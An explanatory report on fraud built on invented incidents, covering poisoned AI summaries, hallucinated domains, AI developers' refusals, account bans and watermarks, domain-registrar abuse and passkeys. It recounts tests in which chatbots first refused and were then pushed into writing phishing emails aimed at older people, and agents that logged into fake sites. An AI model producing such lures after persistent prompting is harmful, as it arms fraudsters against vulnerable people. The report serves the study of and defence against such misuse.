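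An Oregon man allegedly posed as a professional American football player and, with a partner, took $1.3 million from dozens of women. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, he supported his story with manipulated AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. The women who looked him up were following security advice. He allegedly invented an identity, but manipulated AI Overviews could also support an invented breach.

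Chatbots can also repeat planted stories. According to the AI Incident Database, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. That network had flooded the internet with its claims. A fraudster inventing a breach at a small company might need far fewer pages, because a chatbot would find little else about the company's security. But an assistant that searches the web might find the company's denial first. In the Boots experiments, AI agents accepted an unsupported claim from a single publisher three times out of four, which suggests that planting a false story once may sometimes be enough.

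Criminals have also exploited AI mistakes they did not cause. Language models sometimes give people web addresses that don't exist. According to the OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), attackers have registered such addresses and used them for phishing and malware. This lets them control what visitors see, which they could not do with a mistaken article on someone else's news site.

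### Accidental and deliberate stories as support for a later message

Sullivan and Callow argue that criminals could use an invented breach as a pretext for phishing emails or for calls from a supposed IT department, but no such attack has yet been recorded. The strength of their argument depends partly on how a mistaken story compares with one that a fraudster invents.

| | Mistaken report | Page the fraudster controls | Claim planted in a trusted place |
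|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Breach that a language model made up | Maltese budget interviews | Maine notices, false football player |
| Who chooses the subject and timing | Nobody | The fraudster | The fraudster or hoaxer |
| What a separate search finds | A report by an unconnected publisher | Usually nothing | The claim itself |
| Who can remove it | The publisher | The web host, or browsers that block it | The owner of the site or search engine |
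| Known use in fraud | None | Yes | Alleged for the football player, none for Maine |

*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, argues that AI errors are a distinct form of misinformation because nobody has to intend to deceive. A customer who searches for news of a breach can't tell a mistaken report from a deliberate fake. The mistaken report may be more convincing, since it can appear on a reputable site with no link to the fraudster. But a fraudster can't choose which company the mistaken report concerns, and has to notice it and find that company's customers before someone corrects it.

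Criminals might have enough time to exploit a mistaken story while it is still online. Ars Technica's false quotations stayed up for two days, the false Discord notice for about four, and Trend Micro's Gmail page for eight, while fraud about the CrowdStrike outage began within about eleven hours. Criminals who already have a mailing list and a fake login page could put a mistaken story into their next batch of emails, much as the CrowdStrike fraudsters did with a real one.

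How much fraudsters would gain from a false report depends on how many people search for the story. Suppose 1,000 people are ready to act on a fraudster's message. Those who don't search all go ahead. Of those who do, 10% go ahead if they find nothing and 60% if they find a report. For a minor request, such as a password reset, perhaps 200 people search, and a false report raises the number of victims from 820 to 920. For a request to move their savings, perhaps 800 search, and a false report raises the number from 280 to 680.

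These shares are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever people check large requests more often than small ones. It fits the known cases, in which fraudsters faked news or search results mainly to win large sums through investment and romance scams. The Pushpaganda operators, who only needed people to tap, did not try to support their false warrants.

A mistaken report is also less useful to a fraudster because the company may respond quickly. In CyberScoop's first incident, the company was drafting statements within hours. VRChat publicly denied its supposed breach while the notice was still on the state's website. Customers who then searched for the breach could find the denial as well as the report.

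## What AI developers can do: refusals, account bans and content marking

Some of the fraudsters described so far used AI systems. The Pushpaganda operators used one for their articles and pictures, and police in Nepal allege that a man made a false bank statement with ChatGPT. A developer can refuse to produce such material, close the accounts of people who ask for it, or mark its system's output so that others can recognise it later. Developers also run the assistants that people ask whether a story is true.

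### Why a false incident is hard to refuse

Many people have honest reasons to ask an AI to write about an invented incident. A hospital rehearsing for an outbreak needs a notice about one that hasn't happened. A company's press office drafts its breach statement before any breach, with blanks for the date and the number of customers affected. Novelists invent kidnappings, and firms that supply employers with phishing tests write false security alerts. A fraudster could use most of these texts with few changes.

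The harm a message does depends on who receives it, whether they know it is an exercise, and where the link goes, and the model has none of this information. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, argue that a message's intention generally can't be determined from its content alone, because a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. For example, a company's real breach notice becomes a phishing lure when someone changes the link.

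Written rules still leave some requests hard to classify. *GuardPhish* (2026) gives instructions for a model that classifies requests to other models as phishing or legitimate. A request counts as phishing if someone could reasonably use the result to deceive people, but invoices, customer support replies and informational messages from authentic sources are legitimate. A request for a breach notice template fits both descriptions.

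Some requests are easier to judge. A drill rarely needs a real bank's name together with a demand for payment, and a novel doesn't need a realistic image of a bank statement. A model could refuse those requests and still write an outbreak notice for a drill, with a fictional hospital and the word "exercise" in the subject line. These safeguards in the text would only inconvenience a fraudster, who can change the name and delete the word in seconds. Refusing to forge a document would hinder him more, because a forged document takes more skill to alter.

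Because fraud is rare among the requests, a filter for false incidents could also flag more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives one million requests for incident-style text, and 0.1% of them are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 900 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
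|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only one flagged request in twelve is malicious, so a developer that refuses them all turns away about eleven honest users for each fraudster it stops. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. These figures are invented, and the real share of malicious requests could be much higher or lower, but any filter for a rare abuse has the same problem.

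### How often chatbots refused

In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for emails that would deceive older people. According to Reuters (2025), the chatbots mostly refused when a request was clearly meant to defraud, but all six wrote deceptive emails at some point. Four of them (ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) refused at first and then produced false tax demands and false bank alerts, both of which are invented private incidents. The same request could fail in one session and succeed in another. Claude and Gemini consistently refused one set of requests, for emails asking old people for their life savings, but ChatGPT and Meta AI eventually wrote such emails.

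Heiding, who worked with the reporters, ran a more systematic test with Lermen. They sent each of six models 40 requests, ten in each of four categories, and used another model to judge whether each reply contained phishing material. The scenarios included false notices about government benefits and grandchildren in trouble. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories.

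Each category had ten requests, so a result of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. The test also counts some harmless compliance as failure, because the requests in one category stated no criminal purpose and a charity could put the resulting messages in a leaflet about fraud. Heiding and Lermen's results for GPT-5 differ from those of Reuters, which had little trouble getting phishing emails from it. The reporters held conversations with the model, while Heiding and Lermen scored replies to a fixed list of requests.

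The reporters then chose the nine emails, out of several dozen, that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding sent one to three of these to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails.

| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

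Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers. Reuters sets this beside a figure of 5.8% from the security company Proofpoint, for test emails that its clients sent to their own employees. But Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, and the volunteers clicked on only 4.5% of the 268 emails they received. (The counts by chatbot add up to 269.)

The table can't be used to rank the chatbots by how well they deceive people, and Reuters warns against doing so. A chatbot whose 40 emails got no clicks could still have a true click rate of nearly 9%, which is about what Meta AI's emails achieved. The trial had no emails written by people for comparison, so it can't show that AI made a difference. It also provides little evidence about invented incidents, because the two successful emails that the researchers and reporters describe offered a discount and a free coffee.

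The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran a larger evaluation. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) covers romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of a chief executive, which is the closest of the three to an invented incident. According to AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the researchers ran 14 models more than 20,000 times through multi-step tasks and scored the replies with criteria they developed with law enforcement experts. They found that 88.5% of replies gave little that a criminal could use directly. Between 5% and 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from downloadable models whose safety training had been weakened or removed.

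AISI's evaluation used different scenarios and scoring from the 2025 test. A model that gives little help with planning a whole romance scam may still write a false bank alert, which is only a few sentences long. In the evaluation, models without safety training were consistently more useful to fraudsters, but larger and newer models were not. It covered only text, so it does not show how well voice and image generators refuse fraudulent requests.

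Among the earlier cases, refusal would have mattered most for the bank statement allegedly forged in Nepal, because few honest people need such an image. It would have mattered hardly at all for the false LastPass alert, a short email that could have been written without AI.

Developers also lose customers when they refuse requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that whoever has the least restrictive policies gains an advantage in traffic. Publicity encourages stricter policies, at least for a while. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told it about the results, but declined to describe the changes.

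### Closing accounts

A developer that monitors accounts can judge a pattern of requests instead of a single one. Suppose the million requests in the earlier example come from 50,000 accounts that make 20 each, and 50 of those accounts belong to fraudsters. The developer doesn't refuse a request because of one flag, but reviews any account with three or more. About one in 1,000 honest accounts, or 50 in total, would reach three flags by chance, as would virtually all 50 fraudulent accounts. About half of the reviewed accounts would be fraudulent, compared with one in twelve of the flagged requests.

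The calculation assumes that honest users trigger the filter at random. In practice, a firm that writes phishing tests would trigger it every day, but a human reviewer could check whether the firm exists. Reviewers can also see work that a filter for false incidents would miss, such as translating chats with victims or keeping staff records.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a scam operation that was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its workers ran investment, romance and gambling scams. They also posed as police officers and told people to pay fines for serious crimes they had not committed. The workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports and legal notices.

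The invented crime works like the speeding ticket in the San Diego trial, but the threat is much larger and a document supports it. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people across all their schemes. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. It gives no separate figure for the false fines.

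The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, where some of the conversations took place. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI also found records of workers' debts, salary deductions and apparent detention, so some of the people behind the accounts may themselves have been victims of trafficking.

OpenAI has reported similar bans since 2025. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In February 2026 the company reported a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, which probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters (Sophia, 2026). *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI* (Robbie, 2026) describes another group, which offered to recover money for fraud victims while posing as law firms, real lawyers and American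 law enforcement. This group exploited a real event, the original fraud, which the victims knew had happened, and invented only the offer of help.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Reuters in 2025 that it had banned scammers who used its model to make their messages more believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. Someone in an Iranian operation used Claude to build false login windows and pages for an invented Farsi news brand. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the rest, and the work continued until Anthropic banned the accounts.

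Google (2026) reported in February that its threat researchers had seen attackers use AI to make highly realistic phishing scams and that it had disabled the associated accounts.

A security company may be the first to notice a forgery. In July 2025 the South Korean company Genians detected emails that appeared to be from a defence institution, about identity cards for officials with military ties. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1208*, the emails contained hidden malicious software and a forged military identity card with a photograph that the attackers had reportedly made with ChatGPT. Genians attributed the emails to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group.

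Like the vacation notice in San Diego, the story concerned routine paperwork. The message included a card as corroboration, so a recipient who wondered whether the institution was really issuing cards could look at one. Closing the account would have stopped these emails only if OpenAI had acted before the attackers sent them. Refusing to draw a military identity card might have stopped them, though someone could also have forged one with ordinary editing software.

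No developer has shown how many people its bans protect. The threat reports describe accounts and networks, and criminals who lose an account can open another or move to a competitor. In a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic reported that in May 2026 it banned the operator of an unofficial service that gave biology researchers access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. The service also used a more permissive model from another company for requests that Claude would refuse. Fraud networks could do the same, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that banned groups increasingly seemed to be using several models.

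Account bans would have had the best chance of working against Pushpaganda, because its operators needed a steady supply of new articles. HUMAN did not name the AI system the operators used, and a ban might have delayed them by only a few days.

The monitoring is voluntary. Heiding and Lermen propose making it compulsory and making developers potentially liable for losses from inadequate safeguards. Reuters found that existing American laws mostly target the fraudsters. A Texas law against financial scams that use AI-generated media, for example, does not hold AI companies liable.

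### Models that anyone can download

These measures depend on the developer running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer then has no account to ban and no record of what the copy writes. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and AISI notes that such "uncensored" versions are widely available.

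A developer can't recall the small models used in the Braunschweig trial, so a fraudster who is satisfied with their quality doesn't need ChatGPT. The same applies to voice cloning software that runs on a home computer.

Many criminals still use commercial services. Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT, and one called it the most used AI tool there. Security Affairs' *Google* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for malicious software and phishing, but which ran on commercial and open-source models. Developers can still act against criminals' use of commercial services, although the criminals who know how to avoid the developers are the least likely to appear in their reports.

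A ban may also come too late. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so closing his account stopped further design work but did not shut the platform down. Similarly, if a fraudster used a commercial model to build a tool and a downloaded one to run it, the tool would keep working after a ban.

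### Watermarks and signed records

Unlike refusals and bans, which act on the person making the content, marking is meant to help whoever receives it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content. In an image, the generator makes small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, a common method uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key uses both halves about equally, so a detector checks whether the favoured half appears unusually often.

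A detector that counts favoured words needs a fair amount of text. Suppose that marked text uses favoured words 65% of the time, and that the detector may wrongly flag only one unmarked message in 10,000. An unmarked 60-word security alert would contain about 30 favoured words by chance, and to stay within that error rate the detector could flag only alerts with at least 45. Marked alerts average 39, and only about one in fifteen reaches 45. For a 600-word article, the threshold is 346 and the marked average is 390, so the detector would catch almost every marked article. Rewriting some of the words weakens the pattern at either length.

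A signed provenance record is a statement attached to a file about its origin, such as which program made it and when. The program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code and the statement with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the statement is genuine and that nobody has changed the file since. The most widely used standard is C2PA, which cameras and news organisations can also use to sign genuine photographs. A screenshot does not include the record, and many websites strip it from uploads.

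Either kind of mark is good evidence that an AI system was involved. A missing mark means little, because the picture may have been taken with a camera or made by a generator that doesn't add marks, or its file may have lost the record.

Lawmakers in Europe and California have made marking compulsory for many companies. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated, as far as that is technically feasible. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-generated. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

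The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market, and in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to give them until 2 December. On that timetable, the marking duty has only just begun to apply to most of the systems people use. A voluntary code of practice is meant to show companies how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed records with watermarks, on the view that no single technique was sufficient. The Commission planned to finish the code by mid-2026.

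California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The Act doesn't cover text. An amendment delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Large online platforms must tell users about provenance data in the content they carry from January 2027.

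### Three tests of marking

| | Plain-text email | Doctored photograph | News page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible marks | Text watermark | Watermark and signed record | Text watermark, marked pictures, publisher's signature |
| Main weakness | Too short for reliable detection | Unmarked tools, lost records | A mark doesn't show whether the story is true |
| Best placed to check | Mail provider | Platform that receives the upload | Search engine or news feed |

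Marking would do almost nothing against an email like the false LastPass alert, because the text is short and its author may not have used AI. Even a perfect detector of AI text would mostly flag honest senders, since many companies now draft their customer emails with AI. *Paladin* (2025) proposes a tag that a model adds only when it writes phishing content. This would avoid flagging honest senders, but the model would have to distinguish real phishing emails from training drills, and if it could do that reliably, it could refuse to write the real ones. The idea makes more sense for downloadable models, if a developer can build in a tag that survives retraining.

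Content marking is more useful against doctored photographs. In a kidnapping hoax like those the FBI described, a mark showing that AI had edited the picture would be strong evidence of fraud. But a frightened parent won't look for a detection tool before a timed photo disappears. The messaging app would have to check every image and warn the parent, and criminals would then switch to editing tools that leave no mark. Parents might then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the photo is real.

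Marking is more likely to work when a business does the checking. The fundraising site in the Mérignac case could have automatically checked the scammer's uploads for marks before any donor saw the appeal. A mark alone wouldn't prove fraud, since honest organisers also illustrate their pages with AI, but it would justify asking the organiser for proof of a connection with the dead firefighters' families. The picture of the broken bridge in Lancaster would probably have stopped the trains even with a mark, because a railway can't rule out damage by examining a picture.

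News articles are usually long enough for a text watermark to be detected. Google could have used one to find Pushpaganda's articles if the operators' AI system had added it and Google had the key. But a watermark wouldn't show whether an article was false, since plenty of accurate articles involve AI and the Maltese interviews would have been just as false if a person had written them. A publisher's signature would work better against that fraud, because nobody could attach a valid *Times of Malta* signature to a copied page. Readers would still have to notice that the signature was missing, though, and most of them had already overlooked a web address that wasn't the newspaper's.

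### Asking an assistant whether it happened

People increasingly ask chatbots whether something is a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate is based on the company's internal data and measures how often people ask, not how often ChatGPT answers correctly.

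Before confirming an incident, an assistant should look for a statement from whoever is in a position to know, and tell the user if that organisation hasn't commented. Finding a report of the incident isn't enough. Requiring two sources wouldn't work either, because ten websites can repeat one mistaken article, and a company's announcement of its own breach is sufficient by itself. For the false VRChat notice, a good answer would have been that someone had filed a notice in the company's name and the company had not yet commented.

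Waiting for confirmation of a flood or fire can be dangerous. One notice on the emergency agency's own website should be enough to confirm an evacuation order, and people who leave unnecessarily lose a few hours. Fraud victims rarely need to act within minutes for their own safety, but criminals often claim that they do, so the assistant should treat protecting them and paying someone as separate steps.

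Even a correct answer about the incident can mislead. On 19 July 2024, an assistant could have correctly told a worried administrator that the CrowdStrike outage was real, and the administrator might then have trusted the fake repair file in his inbox. A better answer would add that the email could still be fraudulent and that the repair instructions are on CrowdStrike's customer portal. Directing people to the official source is useful whether or not the incident happened. Someone who asks about a LastPass breach can safely open the vault directly and look for a notice, so the assistant can recommend this without first establishing whether there was a breach.

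No evaluation has tested these answers on people who had just received a fraudulent message, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. In Boots's experiments, AI agents running on a small model were far too ready to believe a single publisher. *FraudShield* (2026) tests a defence for models that receive fraudulent messages. In one of its successes, the model advised checking an urgent message and reporting it. One of its failures involved an offer for a software plugin, sent to Llama 3.1 in the role of a software developer.

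The risk is greater when the assistant can act. 1Password's *Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) Demo* (2026) shows AI agents that summarised phishing emails without recognising them as phishing and logged into fake websites. This vendor demonstration doesn't measure how often such failures happen, but an agent that can read mail and fill in passwords may complete the fraud before its owner sees the message. Developers could require the owner's approval before an agent enters a password or sends money because of an incident it has only read about in a message.

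## What others can do: domain names, feeds, sign-in, payments and official notices

Training cut clicks by only 1.7 percentage points in the San Diego hospital trial, which is a reason to look for measures that work even when the recipient believes the story. Companies that sell web addresses, recommend news, run login pages and move money each control a step the fraudster needs. Most measures they can take work as well against a fraudster who writes his own messages, though content marking helps only if AI made the content.

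| Measure | Step it interrupts | Must it detect AI? | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on new domain names | Setting up the fake page | No | Delays, identity checks, wrongful suspensions | Good on where criminals buy names, weak on victims |
| Feed filters, notification limits and browser warnings | Reaching people | Only some feed filters | Fewer readers for small publishers | Mostly companies' own tests |
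| Passkeys | Handing over a password | No | Setting up and recovering accounts | Strong against fake login pages |
| Payee checks and payment delays | Sending the money | No | Extra warnings and late payments | Sound reasoning, little measurement |
| Reimbursement | None directly, as it follows the loss | No | Costs that banks may pass on | Good on refunds, weak on prevention |
| Notices that people can verify | Checking the story | No | More effort to act on a real notice | Small studies of related behaviour |

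### Why phishing names cluster at certain registrars

A fraudster who copies a bank's login page often buys a new domain name for the copy. Registrars sell the names, and registries run the endings, such as .com and .top. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, sets the contracts for generic endings like these. Country endings such as Denmark's .dk have their own rules.

Criminals buy many domain names. The consultancy Interisle counted 85 million names created under generic top-level domains in 2025, of which 8.5 million, or 10%, were on blocklists by May 2026 (Rose and Aaron, 2026, *Submission of Interisle research report*). Five registrars had sold half of the blocklisted names. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that blocklists reflect a name's general reputation, a looser standard than the evidence a registrar needs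 to shut a name down. The true share of names bought for phishing could therefore be lower than 10%, although blocklists also miss some.

In *INFERMAL*, a study funded by ICANN, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) examined what draws criminals to particular registrars. They began with 534,000 web addresses that appeared in three phishing feeds between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked websites with honest owners, they kept only domain names that were under 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry disabled within a month. For 14,474 of these names, they had daily records of what the registrar charged and offered.

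They also tested the registrars by opening accounts with malformed contact details and adding domain names containing "facebook" or "office365" to the shopping cart. Only two registrars blocked these names. Another automatically recommended one of the names for an official Facebook login page.

The main analysis counts the phishing names for each pair of a registrar and an ending, such as NameSilo and .top. It covers 1,066 pairs and 14 features, in a model of this form:

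**expected phishing names = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)**

Each x is a feature, such as the size of the discount in dollars, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Adding one unit of a feature multiplies the expected number of phishing names by e^b. For discounts, b is 0.398 and e^0.398 is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more phishing names.

| Feature | Coefficient | Phishing names |
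|---|---|---|
| Each dollar of discount | 0.40 | 49% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 0.07 | about 7% more |
| Free web hosting | 0.63 | 88% more |
| Registering names or opening accounts by program | 1.61 | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | −1.01 | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −1.21 | 70% fewer |
| Free security certificate | −1.67 | 81% fewer |
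| Time until a name is disabled | −0.0001 | almost no difference |

The 49% figure is for discounts, although Interisle's report describes it as the effect of a dollar off the price. The figure for the price itself is only about 7%.

These are associations, and some of them can't be causal. A free security certificate makes a phishing site look better, so it is hard to see why offering one would deter criminals. Free certificates were available for only 235 of the phishing names and free hosting for only 254, so both estimates may reflect a few unusual registrars. The discount estimate can't hold for discounts of every size, because if each dollar off multiplied phishing by 1.49, a $10 discount would multiply it by more than 50.

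The model also has no variable for how many names a registrar sells. Suppose one registrar sells 100,000 names, 1,000 of them for phishing, and another sells 20,000, 200 of them for phishing. If only the larger one lets customers register names with a program, that feature is associated with 400% more phishing names, even though the phishing rate is 1% at both.

Nosyk and colleagues' second model partly deals with this by comparing the phishing names with about 15,400 legitimate ones, sampled to match registrars' market shares, to estimate the odds that a given name is malicious. Only two features still made a statistically significant difference: a $10 discount went with about 14% higher odds, and restrictions went with 19% lower odds. Registration by program, free hosting, and email or phone checks made no clear difference, so registration by program and free hosting may appeal to honest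 customers as much as to criminals.

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) also warns that the percentages are correlations, and adds that phishing names cost an average of $4.71, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones. It suggests that restrictions did not seem to deter legitimate customers, but the results of the two models suggest otherwise. If restrictions cut the number of phishing names to 37% of its former level but the odds of a name being malicious only to 81%, legitimate registrations must have fallen to about 46% (0.37 ÷ 0.81). This calculation is rough because the models use different data, and few people may want some restricted domain endings anyway, but it does not support the idea that restrictions have no effect on legitimate users.

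The quality of the identity check also matters. ICANN points out that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require one, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is among the most abused domain endings.

### Price, displacement and speed

Higher domain name prices would hurt mass phishing most. Heiding's group estimates that an automated spear phishing email costs about 5 cents, including one cent for the domain name. If the price of the name doubled, the email would cost 6 cents, and the fraudster would have to take about $4.70 from each victim to break even, up from about $4. That increase would deter hardly any fraudsters who are after a person's savings.

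Criminals can also move elsewhere when one registry or registrar becomes stricter. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study of .cn, which found that spammers switched to other domain endings after the registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. One registrar acting alone may therefore protect its reputation without protecting many victims.

Suspending domain names at the registrar could still disrupt some scams based on invented incidents for a while. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) examines 67,907 names that criminals used to demand road tolls that nobody owed, a small private debt like the false speeding ticket in San Diego. Criminals bought 72.9% of the names through one registrar and registered more than half of all the names in the first quarter of 2025. Using registration data alone,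 the researchers predicted with 80.4% accuracy which names would be suspended. But every name in the data was already a confirmed scam, so the result doesn't show how many honest names the same method would flag.

Criminals don't seem to avoid registrars that disable phishing names quickly. Nosyk and colleagues found that a registrar's speed made almost no difference to where criminals bought names. Reporting names to registrars didn't get them disabled sooner, probably because registrars already followed the feeds. The 768 names they reported stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after being blocklisted, against 61 minutes for names they had not reported. Fast removal still protects people, because a page that disappears after an hour can't deceive anyone after that.

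Those times also make the response look faster than it was, because the study left out any name that nobody disabled within a month. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) instead followed phishing domain names until they were deregistered, which took an average of 11.5 days after detection.

### What registrars must do, and what may change

ICANN's contracts define "DNS abuse" as malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. According to ICANN's *Advisory*, amended duties took effect on 5 April 2024. The DNS Research Federation explains that a registrar with actionable evidence that a domain name is being used for such abuse must promptly act to stop or disrupt it. A fake login page clearly qualifies, but a fake charity that takes real donations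 may not, unless it also steals card details.

ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) lists 463 investigations under the new duties by 5 December 2025, and four formal breach notices. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action had risen from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. This shows that reports are handled better, but not necessarily that there is less phishing. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* reports that a registrar that repeatedly failed to act on phishing reports was due to lose its accreditation on 11 September 2026.

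Registrars currently have to consider only the name that someone reported, so a criminal with 200 names might lose them one at a time. GNSO, the body that makes ICANN's policy for generic endings, proposes a broader check in its draft *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026). A registrar with evidence against one name would have to check for others linked to it, for instance through the same account, servers or naming pattern. The draft covers only names at the same registrar and excludes hacked websites. It requires the check to be "prompt" but sets no fixed deadline.

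Interisle's report cites ICANN research suggesting that the check could find many names. For every three blocklisted names, criminals seem to have registered two more in the same batches that were on no blocklist. However, a criminal could evade the check by spreading purchases over several accounts and registrars. Commenters broadly supported the plan but wanted protection for legitimate names with only a weak link to an abusive one, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*.

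The GNSO has postponed a second policy process, on automated registration. In October 2026, ICANN's committee of governments asked for the linked-name rules to take effect before the next group of new domain endings opens, as Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports. The committee also wants registrars to finish checking an owner's contact details before a name starts working. Registrars now generally have 15 days to do this, and criminals used one of the CrowdStrike lookalike names on the day they registered it. Talks are to continue in March.

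The case for checking first rests partly on the 70% figure, which did not hold up in Nosyk and colleagues' second model. Criminals can pass an email or phone check with a disposable address or temporary number. An identity check would be harder to pass, but it would burden honest people more and encourage the use of stolen documents.

Abuse is probably much more common among new domain names than among AI requests, which gives checks on names an advantage over filters on requests. If 10% of new names are malicious, a check that stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 1% of honest ones would stop 90,000 malicious and 9,000 honest names in every million, so about ten flags in eleven would be right. But with 85 million new names a year, the check would wrongly stop about 765,000 honest registrations, and those customers would need a way to appeal. ICANN's contracts don't require one for names suspended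 over abuse, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. CENTR, the association of European country registries, wants more checks for riskier registrations instead of treating every customer as a possible criminal.

None of this stops criminals who use other people's websites. Lim and colleagues classified 66.1% of their phishing domain names as maliciously registered, and Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) puts the share at 77%. The owners and hosts of hacked sites are mainly responsible for dealing with the rest.

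### Feeds, notifications and browser warnings

A news feed shows people stories they did not look for, so its operator can stop showing a false story without removing it from the web. Google did this with the Pushpaganda articles in Discover. Detecting AI-written text doesn't show whether a story is true, so the site's history is probably a better guide. A feed could hold back reports of arrests, breaches or disasters published by sites that appeared only last week.

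The delay would harm new and small publishers, such as a local paper that has just moved to a new web address and is first to report a real flood. Limiting the delay to recommendations would reduce the harm, because anyone searching for the flood could still find the article. But it would not stop a fraudster who plants a false breach report for people to find through search. Search engines could show a site's age next to its result, or place a statement from the company named in the report above it.

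The next step in a campaign like Pushpaganda is the request to send notifications, which browsers control. Mozilla reported in 2019 that Firefox users refused or ignored about 99% of these requests, and since early 2020 Firefox has shown a request only after the user has interacted with the page. This does little harm to honest sites, but it mostly removes unprompted requests, because a dishonest site can still put a button over the article and make the request when someone presses it.

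In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would withdraw notification permission from sites that send many notifications and get little response. Google said that fewer than 1% of notifications got any response, and that total clicks barely fell in its tests. Automatic withdrawal is useful against Pushpaganda because the fix to Discover left existing permissions in place. But the operators wrote their false warrants to be tapped, so Chrome might not withdraw permission if someone had tapped a few of them.

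Browser warnings appear after someone clicks a link, and only if the page has already been reported. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a phishing name and its appearance on a blocklist. This figure overstates the danger, since criminals may register a name some time before using it. The researchers also cite an earlier estimate that 75% of victims may reach a phishing page before it is blocklisted. For fraud about a sudden event, most of the harm may come in the first hours.

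### Passkeys and what they leave open

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The customer's device creates the pair, keeps the private key, and gives the public key to the website. At each login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The browser offers a passkey only to the domain it was created for, so a lookalike site can't use it, even if the customer is certain the site is genuine.

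One-time codes don't have this protection. A customer can type a code into a fake page, and the criminals can pass it on to the real site within seconds. Later versions of the fake 1Password pages asked for these codes.

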